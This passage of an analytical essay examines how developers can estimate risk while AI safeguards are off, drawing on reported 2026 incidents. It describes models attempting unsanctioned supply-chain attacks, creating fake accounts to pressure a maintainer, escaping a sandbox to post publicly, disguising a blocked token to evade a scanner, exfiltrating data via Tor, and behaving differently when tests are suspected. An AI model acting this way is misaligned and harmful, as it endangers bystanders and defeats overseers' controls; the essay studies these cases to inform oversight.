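He calculates the matching probability as C / (C + N), which ignores I. An expert who knows a lot and one who knows almost nothing can therefore state the same probability.

Suppose a developer will switch off a safeguard for an hour only if the probability of serious harm is at most 1 percent. It is considering doing so for two systems, an internal tool with a long record and a new public agent. The numbers in this example are invented.

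| System | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tool | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Public agent | 0.002 | 0.398 | 0.600 | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Public agent after more tests | 0.002 | 0.968 | 0.030 | 0.5% or less | 3.2% |

Both systems meet the 1 percent limit. If the developer also requires a Plausibility of no more than 2 percent, only the internal tool may run without the safeguard. More tests of the public agent could turn most of the ignorance into evidence against harm, as in the last row, but its Plausibility would still be above 2 percent. The developer would then have to test further, restrict who can use the agent or keep the safeguard on.

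The developer could obtain the triplet by asking the two questions Lohn wants policymakers to add: how strong is the evidence that the harm will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The second answer can change the result a lot. In one of his examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent and the Plausibility is 100 percent. If they are certain that the rest points to safety, Dempster's rule, a standard method, gives 4.2 percent for both figures. Yager's rule, which counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent.

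Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts are still trying to quantify something they may not know. They have also had more practice with probabilities. The rules above assume independent evidence, so a developer should not use them to combine estimates from two employees who read the same test report.

A defender of ordinary probability could say that the developer doesn't need a second number, because probabilities are betting rates and a rational person chooses the action with the best expected result. *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction* (2026) accepts that this is technically correct, but notes that the starting probabilities become hard to justify when uncertainty is deep. The average risk may be all the developer needs for a single window with no chance to learn more. As the two views of the 5 percent risk showed, the developer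 needs more than the average when it can test first, extend the window or run many copies. A full set of weighted failure rates can handle those choices, if somebody can defend the weights.

Plausibility is more useful when nobody can estimate the failure rate, but a strict Plausibility limit may forbid almost everything new. To meet the helicopter target, the developer would need evidence against harm that left no more than one part in 20 million of doubt. A developer could reserve the Plausibility limit for harms it could not reverse, such as releasing instructions for a biological weapon, and judge milder failures by their expected cost.

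## Check whether the rate changes during the window

A failure rate that is accurate at the start of an exposure window can become wrong before the end if the system or the way people use it changes. Some dangers arrive all at once, when somebody switches a system on, and a rate per hour can't describe them properly.

### Dangers that come with the first minute

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates the longer you stay in it. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has another year to do so. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and it doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes.

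Multiplying a rate by a time treats every risk as a state risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous from the moment its developer switches it on, and that a dangerous system would do its harm at once. If the developer treats the 10 percent as a yearly risk, it will divide by 365 and put the risk of running the system for one day at 0.027 percent. The actual risk is 10 percent, even if the system runs for only a minute.

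A short window does help if a dangerous system needs time to do harm. In the earlier example of a system that might have a 50 percent risk of disaster every year, one month was much safer than a year. The developer should therefore ask how soon after the start the system could do harm. If it could do harm within minutes, only work done before the start, such as testing, will reduce the risk.

Many windows carry both kinds of risk. If s is the risk of each switch, k the number of switches, λ the rate while the safeguard is off and t the total time, then for small risks

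total risk ≈ k × s + λ × t

Suppose that each time engineers switch off a filter, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they disable something else by mistake, and that each hour without the filter adds a risk of one in 10,000. One outage of ten hours has a total risk of 0.2 percent. Ten outages of one hour have a total risk of 1.1 percent, because the engineers switch off the filter ten times. Splitting a long window into short ones can therefore increase the total risk. The exception is when the risk at the start of each window comes from a hidden fault in the model itself. If that fault did no harm the first time, switching the same model on again adds little risk, provided nothing else has changed.

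### A rate that keeps doubling

A rate can also rise gradually. If it starts at λ₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is λ₀ × 2^(t/T). Adding up the failures over the whole window gives

expected failures = λ₀ × (T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1)

The table compares this with multiplying the starting rate by the time, for a system whose failure rate starts at one a month and doubles every four months.

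| Length of the window | Failures at the starting rate | Failures if the rate doubles every 4 months | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 12 | 40 | 3.4 |
| 24 months | 24 | 364 | 15 |

The error is smaller than most others in the calculation for a one-month window, but over a year it is large enough to make the argument fail. A developer that will accept 12 failures has a window of 6.5 months, not the full year that the starting rate suggests. Accepting 24 failures would extend the window by only three months.

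A recent record can mislead in the same way. If the failure rate has doubled every four months for a year, the average over that year is less than half the current rate. If that growth continues, the next year will have eight times as many failures as the last. If the number of requests also doubles every four months, failures double every two months, and a one-year estimate based on the first day is 15 times too low.

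Nobody has shown that the failure rates of AI systems double every four months. Four months is a plausible doubling time given the field's pace, since AISI reports that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete alone has been doubling every few months, and that the pace has increased. But a model that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily fail more often. If the developer repairs faults and the rate halves every four months, the one-year total is about 5 failures, instead of the 12 expected at the starting rate.

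### What can change while a system runs

A developer can replace a model with a new version, give it new tools and permissions, or open it to new users. Customers may give it longer tasks without asking anyone. Any of these changes can alter the failure rate while the written argument for the window still relies on the old rate.

New users can raise the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 100 dangerous requests, and one in 100,000 requests from a company's own staff is dangerous. The failure rate is then one in 10 million requests. If the company opens the model to the public, and one in 1,000 public requests is dangerous, the rate for those requests is 100 times as high, at one in 100,000.

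An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how much permissions can matter. AISI was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network, and the agents had open access to the internet. AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

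The worst case involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the real target might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model submitted such code to a real person's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press that person into accepting it. Without internet access, the same model could not have reached anyone outside the test.

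The rate also differed between the models. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the limits in one of its 35 runs (3 percent), and the other nine cases were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent). These numbers are too small to give either rate precisely.

### One test, eight models

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation AISI then built to measure how often models attempt such attacks. Each run gave the model a hard hacking challenge, a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and, in most cases, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the replies from the internet and every other system, so the attacks couldn't harm anyone. AISI wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a model, ran each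 five times for up to 200 turns, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never tried, though AISI gave it fewer scenarios. The exact percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which describes them as rates of completed attacks, but AISI also counted attempts that the simulated project owner blocked.

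A developer that had used Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have expected about a fifth of the attempts Astra made. GPT-5.5's record would have been even less useful, because a hundred clean runs would support an upper bound of 3 percent on its rate, and Astra's rate was nearly ten times that.

The instructions also had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehavior from Astra in early tests, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the number fell to 4 of 49. A company that dropped a sentence like this from its instructions during an exposure window could therefore raise the failure rate sixfold without changing the model. Longer tasks might also raise the rate, because some runs reached the turn limit while the model was still trying to create a fake account.

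Järviniemi and colleagues later reported results for eight models on this evaluation, with slightly different figures for Sol and Astra.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
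| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

OpenAI's rate rose with each version. Anthropic's was far higher for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.8, then fell to 1 percent or less in later models. Neither pattern fits a smooth doubling curve, so a developer is safer assuming that each new version's rate is unknown until measured.

Both trends are hard to interpret. The later Anthropic models were much more likely to recognise that AISI was testing their behaviour, so they may have improved less than the table suggests. Astra may have attacked more freely than it would have if it had thought the targets were real. In 89 percent of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 percent for Sol. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour worrying because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether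 or not the targets were real. They are also worried because Astra sometimes claimed to see flaws in the simulation that did not exist, as when it counted 63 characters in a 64-character code and dismissed the code as fake.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, in which monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of the flagged cases, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard on a live system.

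Both results can be right, since ordinary coding seldom gives a model an impossible hacking challenge and open internet access. For a rough estimate, suppose Astra replaces Sol, the filters are off and both kinds of failure count equally. On ordinary tasks, Astra fails 39 fewer times in 54,218, a drop of about 0.07 percentage points. On tasks like AISI's, its failure rate is 22.9 percentage points higher. Total failures would therefore rise if more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's. A developer can't adjust an old failure rate for a new version with a single factor, because the change depends on what work the new version will do during the window.

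Abilities can change even more abruptly. Sol never got through AISI's hardest hacking test, which GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished in about 15 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it completed, but took a median of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a similar network were exposed for 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would usually finish its attack in time, while GPT-6 Astra usually wouldn't. These times measure what the models can do when asked to attack, not how often they would attack unasked. But they would invalidate any exposure-window argument that relied on attackers needing more than a day.

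### Does experience with weaker systems carry over?

A developer could measure the failure rate of each new version before using it. But some failures may be too harmful to risk even once. For those, the developer has to rely on tests under safer conditions and on experience with weaker models. Researchers disagree about how much to trust this evidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubts that testing can be enough for the most powerful systems. His essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that any plan for surviving artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, has to come from experiments whose failure people would survive. The experimenters must therefore use AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and moving to an AI that could is itself a large change in conditions. Someone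 who handles ten dollars honestly may still steal a billion, because they can judge when stealing is worthwhile.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is Mars Observer, a probe that NASA lost contact with after 330 days, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had sent probes to Mars before, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helped the probe get that far. He argues that the remaining differences between that experience and the actual flight were enough to destroy it, and that the differences between today's AI and superintelligence are much larger.

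A commenter on the essay objects that this leaves the main question open. People who expect to learn from weaker systems can agree that there will be a first critical try. They think that if a misbehaviour appears early, researchers can study it while it is still survivable, and that if it appears late, earlier AI systems may have done much of the safety work by then. How far the lessons carry over is a matter of degree, and the commenter argues that examples from space flight and war can't be used to work out that degree for AI.

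The hopeful case is stronger if harm grows gradually. Developers would then see many small failures before a large one, fix the causes, and check that the fixes also worked on the next, slightly stronger model. After enough successful fixes on similar systems, they could justifiably be confident about the next one.

The earlier correction for a flawed safety argument can be used to calculate how sure a developer must be that tests of an old version apply to a new one. Suppose the tests support a risk estimate of one in a million, but the new version's risk is one in 100 if they don't apply. A developer that is 95 percent sure they apply still faces a total risk of about one in 2,000. To bring the total down to two in a million, the developer would have to be 99.99 percent sure.

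Counting past successes can't give that much confidence. Under the rule for a developer that knows only its own record, the chance that the next upgrade will not succeed after n successful ones is 1/(n + 2). After 20 successful upgrades, that chance is 4.5 percent, and reducing it to 0.01 percent would take about 10,000. The developer needs a reason to think that the next version will fail from the same causes as the last, or that it could contain the harm if the causes were different.

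Past recoveries are evidence about how well failures can be contained. If developers have recovered from all 50 incidents so far without lasting harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 percent on the share of similar incidents that would do lasting harm. But a failure can also disable the means of recovery. In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that a way of fixing mistakes makes a mission less fragile, but doesn't make it as easy to repair as something engineers can walk over to. An AI developer that relies on being able to switch back to an old version should likewise check whether the new version could prevent the switch.

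AISI's results give each side some support. AISI developed the simulation from earlier incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, and it exposed the same kind of attack in models from two companies. So knowing how one model had failed helped AISI find out how others would fail, as the hopeful view predicts. But it did not reveal how often they would fail, since the rates ranged from zero to 60 percent.

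The models' stated reasons for stopping matter as much as the rates. In the runs where GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model may deliver attacks as soon as it can get past those obstacles, as Yudkowsky would expect. Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If those were their real reasons and they would act the same way outside a test, their records are better evidence of how the next version will behave, because the same reasons would still apply to a stronger model.

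Even for a single model, evidence from one situation may not apply in another. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. A developer that had only asked the model questions would have reached the wrong conclusion about how it acts during a long task.

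Forecasts made before each release would be a fairer test of the two views. A developer could use its older models to predict how often the next one will misbehave when it has both the ability and the opportunity to do harm. If the forecasts were close to the observed rates over many upgrades, and each new kind of failure first appeared in a mild form, that would favour the hopeful view. Failures that were severe when they first appeared, or repairs that stopped working on stronger models, would favour Yudkowsky's. According to Help Net Security, AISI considers past incidents a valuable guide, but it calls the problem of spotting failures that no earlier model has shown "urgent and open".

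## Attach conditions, and compare recent AI decisions with them

A developer can't include a failure in its calculation if no earlier model has shown it, but the developer can decide in advance how much damage an unexpected failure could do, who would notice and how quickly they could stop the system. Approval for an exposure window should therefore come with conditions, which matter most when the estimated failure rate turns out to be wrong.

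### Conditions for approval

Before a misuse filter goes down, the developer can limit the model to known customers, remove its most dangerous tools and cap the number of requests from each account. As with EASA's limits for aircraft defects, the developer should take these measures before calculating how long the model can run without the filter, and shouldn't use all of the permitted time if a quicker repair would be easy. If the calculation allows twelve hours and engineers can restore the filter in one, waiting the full twelve multiplies the risk by twelve for no benefit.

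The window needs fixed limits on both hours and requests, and the system should stop by default when it reaches either one. As with the 737 MAX, an expected repair date is only a forecast unless somebody has agreed to stop on that date.

While the window is open, new failures should change the estimated rate. The helicopter rules take engine failure rates from a rolling five-year record, so years of good results can't hide a recent decline. Suppose engines of one type run for a total of 200,000 hours a year, with two sudden power losses in the first five years and 12 in the next five. The rate over all ten years is 0.7 failures per 100,000 hours, which meets the usual limit of one, but the rate over the last five is 1.2, which exceeds it. Five years is far too long for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months. The developer should restart the count with each new version and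 accept that a short record supports only a loose bound on the failure rate.

The people running the system should also agree in advance how many failures will end the window, because otherwise they can explain away each failure as it comes. If a developer claims a failure rate of one in a million requests and allows 100,000 requests, it expects 0.1 failures. If the claim is right, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5 percent, and the chance of two or more is only 0.5 percent. The developer might stop at the second failure if failures are mild, but if they are serious it should stop at the first and accept a 9.5 percent chance of stopping a system that was as safe as claimed.

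A limit on harm has to cover all copies of a model together. If a customer-service agent can make 50 refunds an hour, each capped at $100, then 1,000 copies of it could still lose $5 million in an hour. A $10,000 cap on total refunds across all copies would hold no matter how many failed or how often.

Finally, someone other than the operator should decide whether to extend the window, because the operator loses money by stopping while much of the risk of continuing falls on other people. A helicopter operator has to ask its regulator for approval. An AI developer may have no such regulator, but it could give the decision to an outside body that sees the monitoring data and can refuse the extension.

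### What each safe stage justifies

An extension is easier to defend if the developer started small and can cite the results so far. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for airliners. Flight tests before certification might cover about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made more than 62 million. No test programme can support a prediction for that many flights. But regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, and those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. If each stage doubled the total number of flights, it would take 16 stages, or eight years, to get from 1,000 to 62 million.

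Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out the mathematics of this practice for driverless cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. They aimed for moderate confidence in early use, because nobody can show before wide use that a car is as safe as a good human driver. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping" as tying each stage to a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period.

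A simplified version shows how large the next stage can be. Let θ be the developer's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, r the number of uses so far without a failure, and n the number of uses in the next stage. If there is a fault, it causes a failure with probability p per use. Then

chance of a failure in the next stage = (1 − θ) × (e^(−pr) − e^(−p(r + n))) / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−pr))

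The numerator is the chance that the system has a fault that stayed hidden for r uses and appears in the next n. The denominator is the chance of a clean record, with or without a fault. The developer doesn't know p, so it should use the value that gives the highest risk. That value corresponds to a fault rare enough to have been missed so far but common enough to appear soon.

| Size of the next stage | Highest risk if 50% confident of no fault | Highest risk if 90% confident of no fault |
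|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the clean record | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Equal to the clean record | 17% | 2.6% |
| Nine times the clean record | 40% | 7.1% |

Small stages are much safer than large ones, but the developer also needs some earlier reason to think the system has no fault. If θ is zero, the formula allows a failure rate so high that the next stage would almost certainly fail, no matter how long the system's record is.

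Staging may expose a fault while few copies are running, but it does not make a faulty system less likely to fail eventually. A developer that starts with 90 percent confidence in the system still faces a total risk of up to 10 percent over all the stages. Staging helps only if the early stages are similar enough to the later ones for the fault to appear, and if the developer notices the failure, survives it and stops. A model that waits for a better opportunity, or an attacker who waits for more users, could defeat staging.

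An AI service can also pass through the stages too fast. Ten doublings take the total from a million checked requests to about a billion, which a large public service could handle in a day. The developer should base the length of each stage on how long it takes to check the answers.

Changed conditions weaken the evidence as well. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to somewhat easier surroundings, where 9 percent of scenarios are adverse instead of 14 percent. The assessors start out 80 percent confident in the car's safety and 90 percent confident that the new surroundings are no worse. After 200 clean scenarios in the new surroundings, their confidence in the car's safety is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old surroundings raises it only to about 89.9 percent. More clean scenarios from the old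 surroundings would add very little, and much less than clean scenarios from the new ones.

### How extensions weaken the argument

NASA's Space Shuttle had flown 24 times when *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix on the shuttle's reliability for the commission's report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have expected to lose one shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

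The 24 successful shuttle flights hardly helped to decide between the engineers' estimate of the risk, 1 in 100 per flight, and the managers', 1 in 100,000. Such a record had a 79 percent chance of occurring if the engineers were right and an almost 100 percent chance if the managers were, so it favoured the managers' estimate by only 1.27 to 1. The loss of the 25th flight then favoured the engineers' estimate by 1,000 to 1. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68.

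The problem that caused the accident had appeared on several earlier flights, when hot gas partly eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, but because the gas had burned only a third of the way through one ring, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He compared using earlier flights as proof of safety to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

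The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers expanded the range of damage they considered acceptable, and each decision became the starting point for the next. In Vaughan's account, they were not reckless and mostly followed NASA's procedures, which suggests that formal review may not be enough. Challenger's last launch also took place in much colder weather than any earlier launch, so the previous flights were evidence about different conditions.

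An accepted failure rate could drift in the same way. If reviewers accept a rate 20 percent higher at each review because nothing terrible has happened, the accepted rate after ten reviews will be 6.2 times the original, even though no single step looks large. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing each extension with the original limit and counting near misses, like the eroded seals, as evidence against the estimate.

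### AI decisions in 2026

Several organisations ran AI systems in 2026 without safeguards that they later added, or changed their rules on when systems could run without safeguards. None of them defended the decisions below by multiplying a failure rate by a length of exposure, so it would be unfair to judge those decisions as failed calculations, but the conditions attached to them are still worth comparing.

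| Decision | Missing safeguard | How long | Failure rate stated | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests, July | Misuse filters and limits on internet use | 122 runs, with unsanctioned actions from 25 to 28 July | 10 of 122 runs, afterwards | A security alert |
| OpenAI's first internal use of a long-running model | Monitoring of whole tasks | Not stated | None | Misbehaviour, after which OpenAI paused access |
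| OpenAI's training before its August pause | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Not stated | None | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra |
| OpenAI's training before its September pause | A complete block on internet access | Not stated | None | A monitor's alert |
| Anthropic's new policy, February | An unconditional commitment to keep risk acceptable | No end date | None in the policy | No end set |

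AISI's tests come closest to a deliberate exposure window. The institute was using seven models to compare two simulated networks, and it switched off the developers' filters because they would have hidden what the models could do. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that both choices were common in such tests.

Nobody was watching the runs live. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The exposure included the time it took to notice the actions as well as the time it took to stop them, so a fast shutdown could do little to shorten it.

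A live monitor with a stop rule would probably have ended the tests much earlier. Ten of the 122 runs (8.2 percent) included an unsanctioned action. If the runs had been sequential and independent, and AISI had stopped at the first such action, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within eight runs and a 95 percent chance within 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

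The limit on harm was also weak. The sandbox kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but people outside it had to protect themselves. A volunteer who maintained the targeted software refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it accepts that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

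AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Much as with the shuttle, permission given under one set of conditions carried over to another. In AISI's defence, discovering such behaviour is its job, and it warns that a few events under unusual conditions can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the people the agents approached had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI told GitHub and the affected people what had happened and planned an outside review by METR, although Scientific American reports that AISI declined interview requests. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitors that can block an action during a run.

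### A restored model and two training pauses

OpenAI met a similar problem when it let some employees use a model built to work alone for very long periods. The company's existing controls mostly checked one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted the results publicly on GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token into pieces, disguised them and reassembled them later.

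OpenAI paused access and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

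Small-scale use, a monitor that can intervene and a willingness to stop are good conditions. But we can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from several weeks without a serious failure unless we know the number of tasks. If employees had given the model 300 long tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one serious failure in 100 tasks. With 30,000 tasks, the bound would be one in 10,000.

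The label "low severity" also depends on where the model runs. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command timed out before it ran. It would have done limited damage there, but the same command on a hospital's server could be disastrous. The replay therefore supports limited internal access better than wider use.

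OpenAI's main argument is that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so some failures will appear only in use. The long-running model's failures support this, because the existing tests had missed them. One objection is that limiting use doesn't always limit the effects. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The leaked method was a faster way to train small language models, which was harmless, but closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had leaked something dangerous.

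In August, OpenAI stopped some of its training because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Other work with Astra could resume only after moving to stricter environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

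About three weeks after the large run started, a research model used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot outside the company. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. Fixing the weaknesses that one incident exposed did not show that few other weaknesses remained.

During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. They found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October with no internet access for the models. OpenAI reported, in the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how often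 a model in training might find a harder route. Cutting off the internet is a stronger condition because it limits what a misbehaving model can do, even if nobody knows how often it will misbehave.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

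OpenAI's stop rules have become more exact. In August, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If the likely violation was critical, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent taking 200 actions an hour could take 200 more before anyone stopped it, and 30,000 such agents could take 6 million.

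By November, OpenAI had a central switch called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Each research job can produce output only while Control Room allows it, and output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 30,000 agents could still take about 58,000 actions in that time. The monitoring model can trigger the switch without waiting for a person. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop until it works again, so the breakdown doesn't open a new exposure window.

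### Who may decide to continue

Anthropic changed its conditions for going ahead at all. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 (2026) makes narrower commitments. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. If a close competitor has weak measures, the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to wait, and that situation could last indefinitely.

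Anthropic's reason is that a company pausing alone might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have force, since a promise that nobody expects to hold gives false comfort, and a limit does little to constrain an operator who can rewrite it once it becomes burdensome.

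Under the policy, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its safeguards and whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description, even temporarily. However, Anthropic promises a strong attempt to avoid significant added risk only for "ongoing (as opposed to temporary)" changes, and the policy doesn't limit how long a temporary change can last. A filter could therefore be down for a week, and the public might read about it months later.

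In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its model evaluations from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That is a reasonable trade if risks change slowly, but a failure rate that doubled every four months would rise by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must also approve. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block the decision, and they may finish after Anthropic has made it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews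 and to approve the choice of reviewers, a small step toward an independent decision. It also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

OpenAI proposes a different procedure for training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September. It argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models behave in new ways at each new level of ability.

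Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run's safety would count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for it, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. A veto makes stopping easier than continuing, which is right for an extension. But the reviewers all work for the company that would bear the cost of stopping, and some of them lead the research they are judging. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover training but not the use of finished models.

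OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model was less honest about its actions than the previous version and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi responded to both the decision and the guidelines. He thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but might still not be enough.

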